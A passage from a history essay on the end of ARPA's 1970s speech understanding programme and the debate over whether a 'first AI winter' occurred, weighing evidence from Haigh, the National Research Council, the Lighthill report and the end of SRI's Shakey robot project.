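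Hearsay-II's results are less certain. Reddy, who led Carnegie Mellon's speech group, wrote that its accuracy was similar to Harpy's, but this does not fit his own figures. Erman and colleagues later reported correct interpretations for 90% of test sentences. They may have used an improved version or scored it differently, but even that result only reaches the 10% error limit.

The other two systems are hard to compare with Harpy because they did different tasks. HWIM accepted a fairly general subset of English, so a sentence could continue in many more ways at each point. Lea pointed out in *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions* that researchers had no good way to tell whether a score of 50% on a difficult task was better than 95% on an easy one. Lea had worked on the programme at Sperry Univac and began reviewing it for ARPA and the armed services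 in 1977. He thought BBN and SDC had tried to cover more of English and do longer-range research, which left them too little time to test and refine their systems.

The National Research Council's account differs on two points. It names Hearsay-I as the system that Carnegie Mellon showed alongside Harpy in 1976. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the university had demonstrated Hearsay-I in 1972, and Erman and Lesser (1978), who helped build Hearsay-II, say that the 1976 demonstration used Hearsay-II. The Council also says that nobody tested the joint SRI and SDC system. But Lea visited the laboratories to discuss their final results and found that SDC's system had some success understanding sentences. Both statements could be true if SDC tested its own version without all of SRI's parts, but SDC did have a working system.

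### Why there was no second programme

The timing is the best evidence that the test results did not cause the cut in speech funding. When David Carlstrom, the Air Force major who managed the programme at IPTO, spoke at the workshop on 13 November 1975, ten months before Harpy's demonstration, he already expected the programme to end in another year and did not think ARPA would keep funding speech at the same level. The budget for fiscal 1977, which began in October 1976, was "already on the books". He had some hope for fiscal 1978, and copies of the contractors' recommendations for a follow-on programme were available at the meeting, so a successful test might have brought money back.

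Some of ARPA's research managers later said that the programme had missed its targets. Most of the systems did miss them, but Harpy met them, and the study group had never required every team to succeed. People could disagree about the results partly because nobody had settled the details of the tests in 1971. ARPA tried to correct this in 1975 by asking the teams to add a second, shared task. It then cut the programme's funding by 20%, and the teams dropped the shared task to finish their own systems.

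Carlstrom admitted that ARPA had also given the teams conflicting instructions. It wanted better measurements and a common task, but told them to choose subjects closer to defence. SDC and SRI used a database of 265 American, Soviet and British warships. Carlstrom thought such a subject was very important for selling the budget but probably not for good research.

Harpy's speed and cost were a more serious objection. On Carnegie Mellon's PDP-10 computer, Harpy took about 80 times as long to process a sentence as a person took to say it. A three-second request would have taken four minutes and cost about $5, according to KubeDojo. This was within the study group's rules, which were written for a computer nearly 300 times faster, but an officer in 1976 could not have used Harpy to run a command post.

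Simpler machines were already good enough for some jobs. Donald Connolly of the Federal Aviation Administration told the workshop that he was testing a commercial recogniser for air traffic controllers. It handled fewer than 100 words, spoken with a pause after each one, and was usually more than 95% accurate. He hoped controllers would eventually find connected speech more acceptable, but he could make progress without it.

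The lack of a military customer appears to have been the biggest problem. Bruno Beek of the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center said that his organisation could not find a use for ARPA's systems and had "no way of justifying" work on them. A representative of the Defense Nuclear Agency was more encouraging. He could imagine guards radioing a computer to report an open gate, and said some money might be available in fiscal 1977 and 1978. But he wanted a device for entering information, not a complete speech-understanding system.

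The researchers were partly responsible for this lack of interest. An Army participant said hardly any of their progress reports had reached the Defense Department's document centre in the first three years. Beek complained that useful information had been scarce until a week before the meeting, when a flood of reports arrived.

J. C. R. Licklider, who had belonged to the study group and later oversaw the programme at IPTO, gave a similar explanation in 1988, saying that the programme had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device" and that it "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it". He was no longer running IPTO when the tests took place, so he may not have known all the reasons for the decision. George Heilmeier's own reasons are not established. The closest evidence is Licklider's message of April 1975, in which he reported that Heilmeier would accept speech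 understanding only if the military had a clear use for it. After Beek's remarks, ARPA would have found it hard to argue that this condition had been met.

### The story of the $3 million grant

Popular histories of AI often say that ARPA was disappointed with Carnegie Mellon and cancelled a grant of $3 million a year. The amount is almost certainly wrong, because $3 million was the yearly budget for the entire speech understanding programme, which had at least four other main contractors. According to Newell, ARPA was giving Carnegie Mellon only about $1.8 million a year around 1970 for all of its computer science. Someone probably mistook the programme's budget for the university's share.

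"Cancelled" is misleading too. The programme ran for its full five years, and ARPA refused only an extension, which Roberts had intended but later directors had not promised. The 20% reduction was a real cut made mid-programme, worth about $600,000 if it applied to one full year's budget. Lea still described SUR as a $15 million project in 1977, so that total may be the planned amount rather than what ARPA spent.

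The end of the programme still hurt the laboratories that had counted on more money, but it did not end all the work. Carlstrom expected to be able to fund natural language research under its own heading, so the fall in speech funding may overstate what the teams lost. At the 1977 workshop, the Navy's Mike Curran said that total government and industry funding for voice technology had risen despite ARPA's withdrawal. He gave no figure, and noted that money was moving from research toward finished equipment. The increase did not replace ARPA's support for difficult, long-term problems.

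### ARPA's return in 1984

ARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984, as part of its Strategic Computing Program. Carnegie Mellon, BBN, SRI and MIT took part again. The National Research Council reports that this time ARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. ARPA and the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement agency, ran yearly evaluations with carefully designed tasks and test material.

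Companies and foreign universities also joined these evaluations, and the best methods spread quickly between groups. Many of those methods were statistical. James Baker had brought this approach to Carnegie Mellon's part of SUR with his Dragon system, and researchers at IBM had developed it further without ARPA's money. Critics of the new system worried that groups competing on the same test would all try similar ideas.

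## Did the funding changes cause a first AI winter?

An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI and interest in it both fall. The field as a whole grew quickly from 1974 to 1980, though popular histories often call those years the first AI winter and blame ARPA for much of it. ARPA's new policy did make work harder at the laboratories the agency had favoured. SRI also lost its robotics funding, but this happened too early for the usual explanations to account for it.

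### A name from the 1980s

The term "AI winter" dates from 1984, when Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, a Yale researcher on language, warned that business had become too enthusiastic about AI. They compared what might follow to a nuclear winter, in which researchers would become pessimistic, then the press would, and then sponsors would cut funding until serious research ended. The warning was about the 1980s, and the AI industry began to collapse about three years later.

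In a blog post on metaphors for AI, Nerlich (2025) writes that people were already talking about an AI winter in the 1970s. This is probably wrong, at least for the comparison with nuclear winter, a phrase scientists introduced only in 1983. In an early use of the term for the 1970s, Donald Michie, who had led AI work at Edinburgh, wrote in *Lighthill 17 years on* (about 1990) of people who had stayed in Britain through the "AI winter" after a critical report of 1973. He was not writing about ARPA's laboratories.

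By 2014, Wikipedia's article *AI winter* dated one major winter to 1974–80 and another to 1987–93. It listed ARPA cutbacks in 1973 and 1974 as a separate, smaller episode. George Heilmeier took over ARPA in late 1974 at the earliest, so his policy as director cannot explain cuts in those years.

People who worked in the field have not dated the winter consistently either. Nilsson (2010), who helped build Shakey, calls the mid-1960s to mid-1970s an "Efflorescence" in his history *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, and places "The AI Winter" after ARPA's Strategic Computing Program of the 1980s. But *AI is So Hot, We've Forgotten All About the AI Winter* (Faggella, 2015) quotes Nilsson as saying that the early work had "stalled", and dates the winter to the late 1970s and early 1980s, though those dates may be the interviewer's rather than Nilsson's.

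Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a winter. People can mean any of these:

- Sponsors gave AI less money.
- Researchers had less freedom in how they spent it.
- Fewer people worked in the field.
- Researchers, sponsors or the public had less confidence in it.

Budget cuts, a loss of research freedom, a decline in membership and damage to a field's reputation can each happen without the others. For example, a laboratory can keep its budget but lose its freedom, and a field can gain members while its reputation suffers.

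### The case for a winter

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, rejects the idea of a 1970s winter in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, but he explains well why AI was vulnerable. A handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the early work. They needed large, expensive computers and had no product with clear commercial potential that might attract other sponsors, so they had to keep persuading a few rich sponsors that a great success was close. The risk was already clear from machine translation, whose American funding dried up after a government-sponsored panel criticised the field in 1966.

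The researchers had also made predictions that were not coming true. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". By the 1970s, computer scientists had a mathematical reason to doubt such predictions. Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher whose history of the field Haigh quotes, wrote that the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning all seemed to be "NP-complete (or worse)". Every known method that solves all cases of such a problem can take explosively more work as the problem gets larger. A program that did well on a small example could therefore fail on a realistic one, even with a much faster computer.

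AI lost some of its standing within computer science too. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, were AI researchers. After Newell and Simon shared the prize in 1975, no AI researcher won it for another 19 years. By Haigh's count, nine theoretical computer scientists won it in that period.

Some participants thought that the pressure for applications had damaged the research. McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, blamed the Mansfield Amendment for an emphasis on short-range projects. He wrote that people still often referred to the earlier projects of one major American institution, which he did not name, while its later ones had "sunk without a trace". The amendment's strict test lasted only a year, so McCarthy was probably using its name for the wider pressure that followed. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*,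 a history of AI, describes a "crisis in research funding". Skinner argues that defeat in Vietnam led people to question defence spending, which made money for AI tighter.

The strongest evidence that the funding changes caused a first AI winter is that ARPA's 1975 instructions clearly reduced researchers' freedom. The evidence for a loss of money is weaker, because ARPA planned a level budget for Intelligent Systems that year, and the end of the speech programme was not a general withdrawal from AI.

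### Haigh's evidence of growth

Haigh looked for signs that the AI community had shrunk and found that it had grown. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership therefore grew by roughly 19% a year before 1973 and 23% a year afterwards. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by then one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

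Other evidence also suggests that the field remained active through the 1970s. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and in 1979 researchers founded an independent society, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In Google's collection of digitised books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980.

Haigh accepts that the best-known laboratories may have suffered. ARPA had given its large handshake contracts to only a few places, while AI was spreading to many universities in several countries. But people from the favoured laboratories were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their experience became the field's collective memory. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, Haigh described a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, but said most working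 researchers faced no crisis. No historian seems to have published a direct reply.

His figures are good evidence against an AI winter in the sense of a fall in the number of people interested in AI, but they are less useful for counting researchers. SIGART's bulletin later described part of the AI community as people in other fields who thought AI research might be relevant to them. These people could join SIGART without a research post or grant, so its membership could nearly triple without the number of full-time researchers growing as much.

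The word counts are even weaker evidence. Use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, when ARPA was increasing Stanford's support and starting to fund SRI. Haigh points out that people usually call those years a golden age. That is a fair criticism of the winter story, but it also suggests that word counts are a poor guide to funding. Books attacking AI would also have raised the count, and several appeared in these years.

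The 1977 conference gives a better idea of how the main laboratories were doing. Most of the papers still came from MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon. This surprised the historian Pamela McCorduck, who had expected more from elsewhere because the field had grown so much. Six of the nine invited papers came from Minsky, McCarthy, Simon, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those two. Invitations partly reward past work, but these groups were clearly still active and influential.

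### Money, doctorates and research

In the most direct statement about money, the National Research Council found that the flow of ARPA's AI funds to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", although ARPA demanded more interim reports and more tangible results. This fits a loss of researchers' freedom better than a collapse in funding.

However, the Council gives no yearly figures and does not mention inflation. Its finding comes from a discussion of Lawrence Roberts, who left IPTO in 1973, so it may not fully cover Heilmeier's years. It also leaves out SRI, the one major laboratory that the Council says was hurt by the move away from robotics.

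Later figures show that any fall in funding did not last. ARPA spent $21.6 million on basic AI research in 1984, according to the Council's table. This excludes the new Strategic Computing Program, which the government counted as applied research. Licklider's average of about $4 million a year up to 1975 is roughly $12 million in 1984 prices, so ARPA's 1984 spending on basic AI research was nearly twice the earlier average after inflation. The comparison is rough because the two figures may rest on different definitions of AI, and it does not show how far spending fell in between.

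Counts of new doctorates could show whether the laboratories trained fewer people. The Council graphs American dissertations in AI and related fields for each year from 1956 to 1995 but gives no yearly numbers in its text, so the exact counts for 1974 to 1980 are not established. Doctorate counts would also respond slowly to a change in funding. A student who started in 1970 might finish in 1975, and if a laboratory could not afford to admit a student in 1975, the loss would not appear in the counts until around 1980. A steady count in the late 1970s would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of Heilmeier's policy.

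Research continued. Although McCarthy complained about short-range projects, he thought an important scientific advance began in the late 1970s, as researchers worked out a formal logic for everyday reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For instance, a person who hears that Tweety is a bird assumes that Tweety can fly, but drops the assumption on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Skinner finds it curious that people inside and outside AI doubted the field during an "immensely fruitful" period.

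Galanos (2023), in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, objects to the metaphor because it suggests that technology lay dormant, when research often continued under other names. In his clearest example, from 1989, planners of a successor to Strategic Computing replaced the heading "machine intelligence" with "software". IPTO's changing budget headings in the 1970s could likewise make a fall in AI funding look larger than it was.

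### The Lighthill report

Many accounts cite a British report as a second cause of the winter. The Science Research Council, which funded university science in Britain, asked Sir James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill was a distinguished applied mathematician at Cambridge with no expertise in the field. According to Haigh, the council specifically wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

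Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He supported practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed the "bridge" work between them, which included building robots, because he thought it had produced too little of use to either side. McCarthy replied that this scheme left out almost all of AI's scientific basis. AI researchers studied problem-solving as a subject of its own, separate from engineering and biology.

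Lighthill and McCarthy argued about this in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in London. McCarthy pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, himself an expert on fluids, answered that it was time to give up on turbulence too, which left McCarthy "completely floored". The BBC cut the exchange from the broadcast. McCarthy regretted the cut because he thought the exchange would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a difficult science.

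In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) treats the Lighthill affair as a case study in how scientists see the connection between research and its practical uses. Heilmeier raised the same issue at ARPA, though he wanted military users and Lighthill had mostly civilian science in mind. A short online history, *Lighthill Report*, describes a "massive loss of confidence" among academics and funders in Britain that lasted almost a decade. The next attempt to start a major programme there came in September 1982. The case for a 1970s AI winter is therefore stronger for Britain than for the United States.

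Whether the Lighthill report also changed American funding is disputed. The National Research Council says that it led the Defense Department to set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess ARPA's AI programme. The panel included leading AI researchers but raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. The panel informed Heilmeier, who was then supervising research from the Pentagon. Following James Fleck, a sociologist who studied the field, the Council concludes that the two reviews moved ARPA's money out of robotics and toward "mission-oriented" research.

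Saul Amarel, a Rutgers University computer scientist who later ran ARPA's computing office, disagreed, saying in 1988 that Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country". McCarthy likewise supposed that it had done little harm except to Britain's competitive position. Neither man made ARPA's decisions in 1973, and McCarthy had opposed Lighthill in public, so their opinions do not settle the question. The dates at SRI are a better test, because Fleck's claim is mainly about robotics.

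### When SRI lost its robot

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1966 | ARPA begins to support SRI's work on Shakey |
| 1970 | SRI moves Shakey to a larger computer and starts rewriting most of its software |
| February 1972 | SRI is still doing robot research under an ARPA contract |
| July 1972 | Lighthill completes his report |
| 1972 | SRI reports a new goal, a "computer-based consultant", and the Shakey project ends |
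| Early 1973 | The Science Research Council publishes Lighthill's report |
| Late 1974 or 1975 | Heilmeier becomes director of ARPA |

The evidence for the Shakey project's end date is good. *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) dates the project from 1966 through 1972, as does *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a set of talks that includes recollections from people who built the robot. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office* suggests that SRI first rolled out the robot six years after funding began, but that is too late, because *Life* magazine ran a long story about Shakey in 1970.

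ARPA was still funding SRI's robot research in early 1972. *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (Raphael, 1972), a lecture for a symposium in Tokyo that March, names the agency as the sponsor. But SRI's progress report for the same year, *Artificial Intelligence* (Hart, Fikes and colleagues, 1972), already gives the laboratory's focus as the consultant, a planned program that could guide an inexperienced person through a job such as repairing a machine. The consultant would still need planning and vision, the areas where Shakey's builders had made the most progress, but it did not need a robot.

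Lighthill's published report therefore cannot have ended Shakey. Michie recalled that Lighthill first made his criticisms in private, so someone at ARPA might have heard them in 1972, but there is no sign that anyone did. The American Study Group came later, if the Council is right that Lighthill's report prompted it. Heilmeier was not yet director, and Roberts was still running IPTO. The Mansfield Amendment is not a good explanation either, because ARPA rejected no projects in its 1970 review and the robot work continued for about two more years.

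Fleck could still be right about the period after 1973, when the two reviews may have made it harder for SRI or anyone else to get money for a new robot. If so, they reinforced a decision that ARPA had already made.

Edward Feigenbaum gives a simpler reason in Kuipers and colleagues. He says that ARPA shifted its support from robotics to speech understanding and programs built on expert knowledge, and that SRI later did world-class work in both. The speech programme had begun in 1971, so the timing fits. Nilsson (1984), in *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center*, wrote that the centre had endured 25 years of "boom and bust in fashion" and had trained more than a hundred AI professionals. SRI lost its robot project, but no reliable figures show whether its total ARPA funding also fell.
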